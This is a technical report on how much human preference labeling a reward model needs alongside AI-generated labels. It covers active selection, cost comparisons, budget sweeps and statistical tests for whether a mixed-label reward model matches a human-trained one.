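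Active selection of examples can lose its advantage over random selection when the labels come from people instead of a simulation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks, mostly with synthetic labels that always followed the true reward. With labels from crowd workers, no method did better overall with active selection than with random selection. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, so differences between workers may have been part of the problem.

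### Looking for confident errors

Uncertainty sampling misses the pairs on which a model is confident and wrong. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the labeling budget between uncertain and confident cases. A policy answers each question eight times, and the method marks the most common answer as better than the least common one. Some labels go to questions where the answers vary most, and the rest go to questions where the answers agree but that are unlike those the policy has already been shown to answer correctly.

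In the last of four rounds with Llama 3 8B, 83 to 87 percent of the labels selected for the second group were wrong, depending on the dataset. Picking the least consistent answers among the confident cases gave an error rate of 70 to 74 percent.

Finding more errors did not by itself lead to a better policy. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct) after four rounds of 300 labels.

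| Training of Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Choice by two kinds of uncertainty combined | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| *CoAct*, selected labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| *CoAct*, full method | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

With only the selected labels, the method did worse than the combined uncertainty rule on all three tests. It led overall because it also trained on the policy's own confident labels and on new questions modeled on ones the policy had answered correctly. The choice of method mattered less for a stronger policy. With Qwen3 4B, all the methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on GSM8K.

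These experiments used GPT-5, with access to the correct answers, in place of human labelers. The tasks also had objective answers, so they lacked the ambiguity that makes human preferences hard to label.

### When targeting fails

Ambiguous pairs can use up the labeling budget. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people answered questions about court opinions, and language models were less certain on the questions where people agreed less. If preference pairs behave similarly, a rule that selects uncertain pairs will tend to pick ones that people disagree on too. When people are evenly split, one annotator's choice is effectively random, and repeating the label four times, as *RLTHF* does, gives that random choice four times the influence.

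A team can limit this waste by letting annotators skip pairs they cannot decide. It can also have a second person label some of the selected pairs. If the two annotators agree little more often than chance, the rule is selecting ambiguous pairs rather than pairs the AI mislabeled, and the team should change the rule before spending the rest of the budget.

Errors that several models share are harder to catch. *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of preference pairs but with people on only about 80 percent in many cases. Suppose two model judges agree with each other on 90 percent of pairs and each agrees with people on 80 percent. If there are no ties, both judges disagree with people on the same 15 percent of pairs. If people label only the pairs on which the judges differ, they will see 10 percent of pairs and miss all of that 15 percent.

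A reward model that has learned a judge's bias toward long answers gives high margins to the labels that this bias made wrong. *RLTHF* would keep those labels for training and send people other pairs. It could also make the bias worse, because it automatically reverses the labels with the lowest margins, and these may belong to pairs on which the judge correctly chose a much shorter answer. The researchers ask people to check some high-margin pairs at the start, but these make up less than 0.1 percent of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. People checking that many pairs would notice if the judge had badly misunderstood the task, but they would probably miss a moderate bias on one type of pair.

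A team can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for a random sample, which it also needs to measure the judge's average bias. If the AI label favors the longer response in most of the confident pairs where human and AI labels disagree, the team can have people label more confident pairs with a large difference in length next. Selecting pairs by uncertainty or disagreement would have missed these.

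## How small a human fraction is enough?

No single human fraction is enough for every reward model. Published figures range from less than 1 percent to 99 percent, but they are shares of different things, and many come from experiments on policies or classifiers rather than reward models. None of the studies below varies the human share of a reward model's preference labels from none to all while keeping everything else the same. They do show what the sufficient fraction depends on, and a team can measure that fraction for its own data.

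### Three dose–response curves

A dose–response curve plots quality against the amount of human labeling. Its shape depends on what the researcher holds constant:

- With a fixed total, each human label replaces an AI label. The dataset stays the same size while its cost rises.
- With a fixed AI set, the human labels come on top of the AI labels, so both the dataset and its cost grow.
- With a fixed budget, each human label takes the place of all the AI labels that the same money would have bought, so the dataset shrinks.

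The simplest case from the section on weighting shows how far apart these curves can be. The team estimates a single preference rate with a judge that is off by 5 points. At the best weight, N AI labels are worth 100N / (N + 100) human labels, so no number of AI labels is worth more than 100 human labels. The table gives the value of each mixture in human labels, assuming a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.10.

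| Human share of pairs | Fixed total of 1,000 pairs | Fixed set of 1,000 AI labels | Fixed budget of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 10% | 190 | 202 | 135 |
| 25% | 338 | 424 | 147 |
| 50% | 583 | 1,091 | 139 |
| 100% | 1,000 | – | 100 |

If the total number of labels is fixed, all-human data is about five times as useful as a mixture with 10 percent human labels, but it also costs about five times as much ($1,000 instead of $190). If the budget is fixed, the best human share is about a quarter, and buying only human labels is hardly better than buying only AI labels.

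By the formula, an extra AI label adds (100 / (N + 100))² of a human label, and it is worth its price as long as this exceeds a tenth. That holds up to N = 216, which costs about $22. The best split is therefore to spend the first $22 on AI labels and the rest on human labels. With the same judge and task, the best human fraction of the pairs rises with the budget, from 27 percent at $100 to 82 percent at $1,000.

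### Budget regimes in classification

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern and give the clearest account of it. They trained Llama 3 8B not as a reward model but as a classifier, on yes-or-no versions of standard tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Good labels came from the tests' answer keys, and weak labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters. They assigned these labels imaginary costs of $1 and $0.10 each, respectively. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

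The table shows the best mixture found at each budget, averaged over three tests. The last column converts each mixture's shares of labels into shares of spending.

| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Share of spending on good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 1.0 | 0% |
| $65 | 70% | 1.0 | 0% |
| $257 | 77% | 0.9 | about 53% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | about 96% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0.0 | 100% |

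Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes by budget. When the budget is very small, the team can't buy enough labels to train the model fully, even weak ones, and ten weak labels improve the model more than one good label for the same money. With a medium budget, the team can buy enough weak labels to get nearly all the benefit from them, so the next dollar is better spent on good ones. Once the team can afford enough good labels to train the model fully, weak labels don't improve it further.

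In the middle regime, good labels made up only 10 percent of the labels but used about half the budget, so a team that set aside 10 percent of its budget for them would buy far too few.

The best shares are only approximate. At $1,025, a variant that picked the good labels by uncertainty also reached 82 percent accuracy, but with 90 percent weak labels instead of 30 percent. Accuracy varied by 1 to 3 points between random seeds, so a wide range of mixtures may do about equally well.

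Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, training on 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent accuracy with so few labels that Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying. They note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the model's earlier training may partly explain this result.

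Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for reward models. First, the small model that produced the weak labels was trained on 8,000 correct labels, which the budgets do not include. An LLM judge needs no such training, but the comparison still leaves out most of the correct labels used. Second, the tests have right answers, which the pretrained model has largely learned already. A few hundred labels may be enough to draw out those answers, but a reward model also has to learn how people trade off qualities such as brevity and detail.

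### What a label costs

The tenfold price difference in these experiments is close to the elevenfold difference Lee and colleagues estimated in 2024, but more recent estimates are usually higher. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10, and an AI label less than one cent. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, online workers earned about £9 an hour classifying short comments, a much quicker task than comparing two long answers.

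In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated prices for complete preference pairs. For the human price, they divided the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid its crowd workers by the number of conversations collected. The result, which covers only wages, was between $1.30 and $1.55, and they used the lower figure.

| Source of the estimate | Human | AI | Ratio |
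|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.010 | 127 |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

Synthetic data could cost even less. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge compare each pair 32 times and took the majority vote. These comparisons made up about 99 percent of the cost. On helpfulness, a single vote matched the majority 92 percent of the time, and judging each pair only once would have cut the price per pair to about $0.0005.

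A higher price ratio pushes the best mixture toward AI labels less strongly than one might expect, because cheaper AI labels leave more money for human ones. In the worked example, if AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human labels, the team should buy 900 of them instead of 216, but would spend only $9 on them instead of $22.

### Human and synthetic data at the same cost

Banerjee and colleagues used these prices to compare the two sources at equal cost. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses from each dataset, then trained them on the pairs with DPO. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus $13,000 for human data only. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts.

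Synthetic data outperformed human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the win rate leveled off or fell. For example, Olmo 3 7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000.

Human data did little at the same budgets. Policies trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000, two of the three overtook the best policy trained on synthetic data. In summarization, human data never caught up. Qwen 2.5 7B even got worse before it got better:

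| Human summary pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupted the model's existing ability to summarize. The other two base models could hardly summarize before training, so they had little ability to disrupt.

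The researchers also spent 95 to 99 percent of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that human pairs still made up only 13 to 44 percent of the helpfulness data and 22 to 60 percent of the summarization data. These mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than either. With Llama 3.1 8B, the summarization mixtures won 52 to 56 percent of the time, against 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for synthetic data alone.

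The 72 percent result cost at most $1,000. Spending another $12,000 on human data made the policy worse, and a shortage of human labels doesn't easily explain that. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that each source diluted the other. They trained on both in a single run with every pair weighted equally, and did not try training on one source after the other or learning weights for the pairs.

Besides changing who chose the preferred response, the experiment also used different prompts and responses for the synthetic data, written by a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Each policy first learned to imitate the preferred responses, so part of the synthetic budget went toward better examples to copy. A reward model only scores responses, so it would not benefit from better examples in the same way.

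Small human datasets may also perform worse partly because the policy gets too little training on them. With two passes through the data and 16 examples per update, the 76 human pairs that $100 bought gave a policy about 10 updates in each stage, while the 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs gave it more than 1,200. More passes might have helped, but they could also have caused overfitting.

The evaluation also deserves some caution because it relies on an AI judge. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72 and 76 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, so the check provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy there. The judge may also share preferences with the AI that labeled the synthetic data.

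The study is good evidence that it is sensible to start training a small policy on a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data, but weak evidence against mixing human and AI labels on the same pairs in a reward model.

### Replacing human data one example at a time

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports an earlier and more encouraging result. Ashok and May used eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions against a source text. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new claims and questions, with their answers, from the same source texts. They then replaced increasing shares of the human examples with synthetic ones, keeping the total fixed, and trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

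On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90 percent of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10 percent lowered performance sharply. In training sets of 5,000, including 125 human examples (2.5 percent) reliably beat including none. The same pattern appeared with other models and prompts, and in three other languages. The decline also occurred when the test came from a different dataset than the training examples, so the human examples did more than help models fit the quirks of one test.

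Ashok and May then estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match the gain from adding 200 human ones. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the results with synthetic data alone and read the number off the curve.

| Dataset | Average number of extra synthetic examples | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 1,155 | 6 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a text) | 17,333 | 87 |
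| WANLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 17,671 | 88 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 281,951 | 1,410 |

At a price ratio of 67, human examples would be cheaper on all of these except FEVER. At 127, synthetic examples would also be cheaper on ROPES and WANLI. The estimates are rough because they extend the curve well beyond the tested sizes. The median for FairyTaleQA is 36,901, far below the average. Ashok and May read the largest numbers as a sign that adding more synthetic data may never achieve the same performance.

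Like Banerjee and colleagues, they replaced whole examples, not just labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions were longer than people's and followed the source's wording more closely. A few human examples may help mainly by showing the model what real questions look like. AI labels on existing responses do not have this problem, so the sharp drop below 10 percent may not appear in a mixed-label reward model.

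Two sweeps from 2026 come closer to reward modeling. In *MemReward* (2026), some training questions have true rewards, which are not human preferences, and a small network predicts the rewards for the rest. A policy trained with true rewards for 20 percent of the questions scored 2.10 points below one trained with true rewards for all of them. At 70 percent, the gap was 0.48 points. The predicted rewards mattered less than these results suggest, because flipping half of them at random, which leaves no information in a yes-or-no reward, lowered the smaller policy's score by only about one point.

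*EnGRICH* varied how many of the 60,000 pairs used to train a judge had human critiques, testing none, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, while keeping all the preference labels the same. Both the judge's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved with each increase, starting with the first 3,000 critiques, which covered 5 percent of the pairs. Because only the number of critiques changed, these results don't show how many preference labels people need to supply.

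### What moves the curve

A more accurate AI annotator reduces the need for human labels. Mallen and Belrose found that weak labels from a model eight times as large did better alone and left less room for a mixture to improve on them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* includes a similar comparison on summaries with the uncorrected version of DIPO. With the random flips described earlier, the policy's win rate was 19 points lower than with all correct labels. In another test, the AI annotator agreed with the stronger model that stood in for people on 78 percent of pairs, and the win rate was less than 7 points lower. The two tests used different models to judge the results, so the difference between them is only a rough guide.

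The kind of error matters at least as much as the number of errors. If a judge reverses a random 25 percent of its labels, replacing a random tenth of all the labels with correct ones lowers the error rate only to 22.5 percent. A reward model that tolerates random errors as well as those Wu tested would barely improve, so AI labels alone might be enough.

A consistent bias gives the curve a threshold instead. In the length example used earlier, people prefer the concise answer 60 percent of the time and the judge picks it 36 percent of the time. If the team mixes the labels without weighting, the reward model learns the right order only when the mixture favors the concise answer more than half the time:

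0.60 × human share + 0.36 × (1 − human share) > 0.50

The reward model gets the ranking right only if the human share is above 58 percent. Below that, more human labels bring the scores closer together, but the ranking stays wrong. If people label only 10 percent of the pairs, each human label has to count about 13 times as much as an AI label to reach the threshold. So if a study finds that 10 percent human labels had no effect, the reason may be the weighting rather than the value of the labels. Weighting also mattered in practice for the Arena mixture with 45,000 human pairs, where the AI labels did harm until the researchers learned weights for them.

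How much a model still has to learn depends on the base model. In the classification experiments, larger models needed fewer good labels, and the summarization results for Qwen suggest that training on a small dataset can make a model lose a skill it already had. The advantage of larger models may not carry over to reward models, because a larger model could also learn the judge's biases from fewer AI labels.

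The answer can vary by orders of magnitude between tasks, from 6 to 1,410 synthetic examples per human example. Banerjee and colleagues found that $13,000 of human data was enough to compete on helpfulness but not on summaries.

The choice of examples had a smaller effect in the classification experiments. Choosing the good labels by uncertainty raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent at $257, which is within the variation between seeds, and had no effect at larger budgets. *RLTHF* reports much larger gains from targeting, subject to the reservations in the previous section.

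The source of the human data can matter more than its quantity. Banerjee and colleagues also trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores. The study counts these labels as human data, but this report classes them as heuristic. The resulting policies did worse than the untrained models, even after the researchers restricted the topics and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. Policies trained on HH-RLHF, which comes from the same source as the test prompts, did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines.

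### The reported fractions side by side

The table collects the figures most likely to be quoted as an answer to the question, including some from earlier sections.

| Study | Reported share | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldPM* | about 0.05% | human-annotated pairs used last, after 15 million pairs ranked by forum votes | better than the human-annotated pairs alone |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | about 0.4% | human labels relative to the 26 million training pairs | strong benchmark scores, but no all-human comparison |
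| Ashok and May | 2.5% | training examples, fixed total | better than no human examples |
| Ashok and May | 10% | training examples, fixed total | slightly worse than all human examples |
| He and colleagues | 6% | an existing dataset with labels of mixed origin | closed 88% of the gap to using all the labels |
| *RLTHF* | 6–7% | an existing human dataset | policies beat those trained on all the human labels |
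| Mallen and Belrose | 10% | labels bought with a middle-sized budget | best mixture, with about half the money spent on good labels |
| *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* | 20% | pairs with correct labels restored | DDPO closed 60–92% of the gap left by ordinary mixing |
| *EnGRICH* | 20% | pairs with human critiques | better than preference labels alone |
| *MemReward* | 20% | questions with true rewards | 2.1 points below true rewards for all |
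| *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* | 29% | training pairs | better than the human pairs alone, but only with learned weights |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 95–99% | budget | usually worse than the better single source |

The smallest human fractions come from the studies with the most AI labels, so they partly reflect how many AI labels the researchers collected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, more than many all-human datasets contain. For a team planning its own labeling, the number of human labels is more informative than the percentage. Where AI labels help at all, a few hundred to a few thousand human labels were often enough to make a measurable difference, but the studies seldom show that this many matched all-human training.

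### How to run a sweep

A team can measure the curve for its own task before it buys most of its labels. Suppose it has 10,000 human-labeled pairs and a large pool of AI-labeled ones.

1. Choose which curve to measure. A team deciding what to buy needs the fixed-budget curve, and a team that already has its AI labels needs the fixed-AI-set curve. The fixed-total curve shows most clearly what a human label adds, provided that only the label changes and the prompt and responses stay the same.
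2. Set aside a random 2,000 human-labeled pairs for testing, and use the same ones throughout.
3. Shuffle the other 8,000 once and take the first 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Because these subsets are nested, each larger one contains all the smaller ones, and any change in quality comes from the added labels rather than from a lucky new sample.
4. Train reward models on each subset with and without the AI labels, and on the AI labels alone. Without the human-only runs, the team cannot tell whether the AI labels help or whether the human labels are doing all the work.
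5. Repeat everything with at least two more shuffles and training seeds.
6. Compare the average results and their spread at each dose, and plot them against the number of human labels on a logarithmic scale.

Experiments with few human labels need the most repeat runs, because a few unusual labels can change the result. Mallen and Belrose used three random seeds in their experiments on model size, but seven when either training stage had 10 examples or fewer. Wu used five seeds for the smaller reward model and three for the larger one, and tested every run on the same 8,552 pairs.

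The amount of training should be the same at every dose. If the team fixes the number of passes through the data, larger datasets also get more updates, as in the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues. It is better to fix the number of updates and the batch size, and to save the model at regular intervals so that the team can stop runs on small datasets before they overfit. The labels used to decide when to stop are part of the dose. Mallen and Belrose counted them toward the budget, while *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used the same separate 100 pairs for every method. Either choice is fair if the team applies it to every run.

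The best weight for the AI labels falls as human labels accumulate. A team that tunes the weight at 500 human labels and still uses that weight at 8,000 will underestimate the value of the later labels. It should try a few weights for each number of human labels it tests and choose among them using held-out labels that are not in the test set.

Testing five amounts of human labels with two kinds of training and three shuffles takes 30 runs. Three more runs on AI labels alone bring the sweep to 33, before any tuning of weights. Using reward models with half a billion parameters keeps this affordable. The best mixture can change with model size, so the team should then repeat two or three of the amounts with the model it intends to use.

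With 2,000 test pairs, the sweep can detect only fairly large differences. If two reward models disagree on 10 percent of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.7 points. A curve that seems to level off after 2,000 human labels may still be rising by a point with each doubling. Before it stops buying labels, the team can add test pairs or run more seeds at the two largest label counts.

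## How can one tell whether it matches a human-trained reward model?

The most direct test is to train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the policies' outputs. Because this is slow and expensive, developers usually compare how often each reward model agrees with human labels. That is a much weaker test, since reward models with almost the same accuracy can produce very different policies.

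### What "matches" can mean

Most claims of a match mean that the two reward models agree with held-out human labels equally often, but the models may still disagree with each other. If each matches the human label on 75 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, they will pick the same response on only 62.5 percent of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²).

A stricter claim is that both models rank responses in the same order. A team can check this without human labels by scoring the same responses with both models. If the models pick different responses on only 3 percent of pairs, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 percentage points.

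Best-of-N sampling uses only the response that the reward model scores highest, so a model can rank most pairs correctly and still pick a bad response. For example, a model that always scores the worst of sixteen responses highest but ranks the other fifteen correctly will pick the worst response every time, even though it gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5 percent.

A match can also mean an equally good policy after training. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences as well as the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model's scores are all a tenth of the other's. Their accuracy and best-of-N picks are identical, but unless the developer rescales the scores, the penalty for moving away from the starting model will hold back the policy trained on the smaller scores much more. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025),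 a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. This matters for mixed labels because random errors in AI labels shrink score differences.

### How well benchmark scores predict results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25 percent. They tested 113 reward models on it and used each one for best-of-N sampling, picking the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling.

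It was a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. The researchers trained an open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows four of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's own starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
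| Same starting model, less suitable training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same starting model as the policy, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the model it was built on. Reward models built on a different model from the policy did badly in PPO, even when they did well in best-of-N. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy's also hurt, though less. A comparison of human and AI labels is therefore fair only if both reward models start from the same model and are trained on the same kind of prompts.

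In the first two rows, an 18-point difference on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. If a test can't distinguish these two reward models, equal results on it are weak evidence that a mixture matches human labels. A team should first check that its test can detect the difference between AI labels alone and human labels alone.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to judge the final policies in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Nine reward models each labeled responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. Arena's users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three untrained models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

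A reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of its policy's score, with a correlation of 0.77. How well the reward model ranked 20 well-known language models had almost no correlation with the policy's score, and RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models, and the 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

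The negative result for RewardBench may be partly due to developers tuning their reward models to that benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the 20 highest scorers, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Even when the test labels are perfect, a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well a policy optimized against it will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and optimized policies against the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results in best-of-N and 0.61 in PPO. Testing with five responses per prompt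 instead of two raised the PPO correlation only slightly. For PPO, the most informative test pairs combined a very good response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward responses that are already good.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. When they trained the same policy against each, the rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

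The reward model Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40 percent of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, and the reward model RRM-32B did so for 59 percent. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the policy's results at only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasoning was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but the study covers only a handful of reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasoning and checked the answers against it. The measure also doesn't work for ordinary reward models, which give no reasons.

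Other attempts to improve on accuracy have had mixed results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to ranking errors that would harm training. This usually predicts the policy's results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences of individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. With DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no relationship between the policy's accuracy on preference pairs and its win rate, so a team that uses DPO has to test the policy's responses.

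### The recovery ratio

The recovery ratio is the share of the gap between AI-only and human-only training that a mixture closes:

recovery ratio = (mixture − AI only) / (human only − AI only)

This measure is 0 percent if the mixture does no better than AI labels alone and 100 percent if it does as well as human labels alone. The table gives the measure for the policies in *RLTHF*, which had people label either targeted pairs or the same number of random ones. The win rates are against the starting policy, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

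| | HH-RLHF, labels from GPT-4o | TL;DR, labels from GPT-4o | TL;DR, labels from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Recovery ratio, random | 51% | 60% | 29% |
| Recovery ratio, targeted | 137% | 310% | 158% |

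The most impressive-looking result in the table, 310 percent, comes from dividing by a gap of one point. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the targeted policy did equally well, but its recovery ratio was half as high because the AI-only policy was worse. The ratio therefore depends as much on the two baselines as on the mixture.

*RLTHF* gives no error bars, but its 4,000 test prompts imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for each win rate. If the errors are independent, the difference between two policies is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. The one-point gap on TL;DR could be zero or even negative, so the data put no upper limit on the ratio. On HH-RLHF, where the gap is 6.5 points, the 51 percent for random pairs could be from about 20 to 80 percent. These intervals are probably somewhat too wide because the policies answered the same prompts, but they leave out variation between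 training runs.

A report should give the raw results for AI-only, human-only and mixed training, along with the gap between the first two and its uncertainty. The ratio is useful only if that gap is several times its standard error. A ratio well above 100 percent is not a match either. It means that the mixture beat the human-only baseline, possibly because that baseline was weak.

Wen and colleagues use a related measure that starts from the untrained policy instead of the AI-only policy. On TL;DR, the untrained policy would win 50 percent of the time against itself, so human labels added 10.2 points and GPT-4o's labels added 9.2, or 90 percent as much. This measure shows that AI labels alone had left little to recover, which is less clear from the recovery ratio.

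### Testing for a match

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two reward models match, because a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose the mixed-label reward model is 4 points less accurate than the human-trained one, and the two pick different responses on 15 percent of pairs. With 200 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy difference is 2.7 points, so about 70 percent of such tests will find no significant difference.

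Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes the two reward models differ until the data show that they match. The team chooses a margin, the largest difference it will ignore. It calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and declares a match only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end of the margin.

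Pairs on which both reward models pick the same response don't affect the difference in accuracy, because both are right or both are wrong. If the mixed-label model alone is right on b pairs and the human-trained one alone is right on c, out of n in total, then:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

For example, suppose the mixed-label model and the human-trained model disagree on 600 of 4,000 pairs. The mixed-label model is right on 285 of these and the human-trained model on 315, so the mixed-label model's accuracy is 0.75 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.61. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +0.3 points, so the two models match within a margin of 2 points.

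To find the number of test pairs in advance, the team needs the margin and the share of pairs on which the models disagree. If they are equally accurate, a 90 percent chance of passing requires:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × share of disagreements / margin²

With 15 percent disagreement and a 2-point margin, the team needs roughly 4,000 human-labeled test pairs. If it only wants to show that the mixture is not worse by more than that margin, about 3,200 are enough. A mixture that is truly one point worse will pass only half the time with 4,000 pairs, and would need about 13,000 to pass 90 percent of the time.

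If the team only wants to compare these two models, it can run both on 4,000 unlabeled pairs and have people label just the 600 or so on which the models disagree. Labeling all 4,000 would also give each model's accuracy and let the team reuse the set for other mixtures.

The margin allowed for a match has to be well below the gap between AI-only and human-only training. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues at Google, that gap was 5.1 points of accuracy on summaries, so a 2-point margin would require the mixture to close at least 61 percent of it. If the gap is only one point, AI labels alone would pass with the same margin, so passing would not be evidence that the human labels helped.

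These calculations apply only to the two reward models being compared. A comparison of the training methods also has to account for variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, comparing one run of each method adds a standard error of 1.4 points, more than twice the error from the test pairs. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this added error to 0.6 points.

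### Flawed test labels and weak baselines

If the test labels come from the same AI judge as the training labels, or from one with similar faults, a reward model that has learned the judge's bias can score higher than one that has learned the human preference. In the length example used throughout, people prefer the concise answer 60 percent of the time and the biased judge picks it 36 percent of the time. On such pairs, a reward model that has learned the human preference will agree with 60 percent of the human labels but only 36 percent of the judge's. One that has learned the judge's bias will agree with 40 percent of the human labels and 64 percent of the judge's.

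AI labels can be hard to spot in a public benchmark. In the factuality section of *RewardBench 2*, GPT-4o judged which responses were accurate. The researchers kept a question only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed about 30 percent of the questions, and they checked some of the rest by hand. The two models can still make the same mistake. *RLTHF* used a Claude model to judge policies trained on GPT labels, and asked it to favor concise answers. Using a judge from a different model family guards against self-preference, but not against biases that both families share.

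The human-trained baseline can also be too weak. A reward model trained on 2,000 human labels is easy to match if more labels would still raise its accuracy, so anyone claiming a match should always report how many labels the baseline used. The baseline's training settings should also be chosen as carefully as those of the model compared with it. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass through the data sometimes helped. They trained reward models on 18 combinations of starting model and data, and for eight of these the best model had used two passes.

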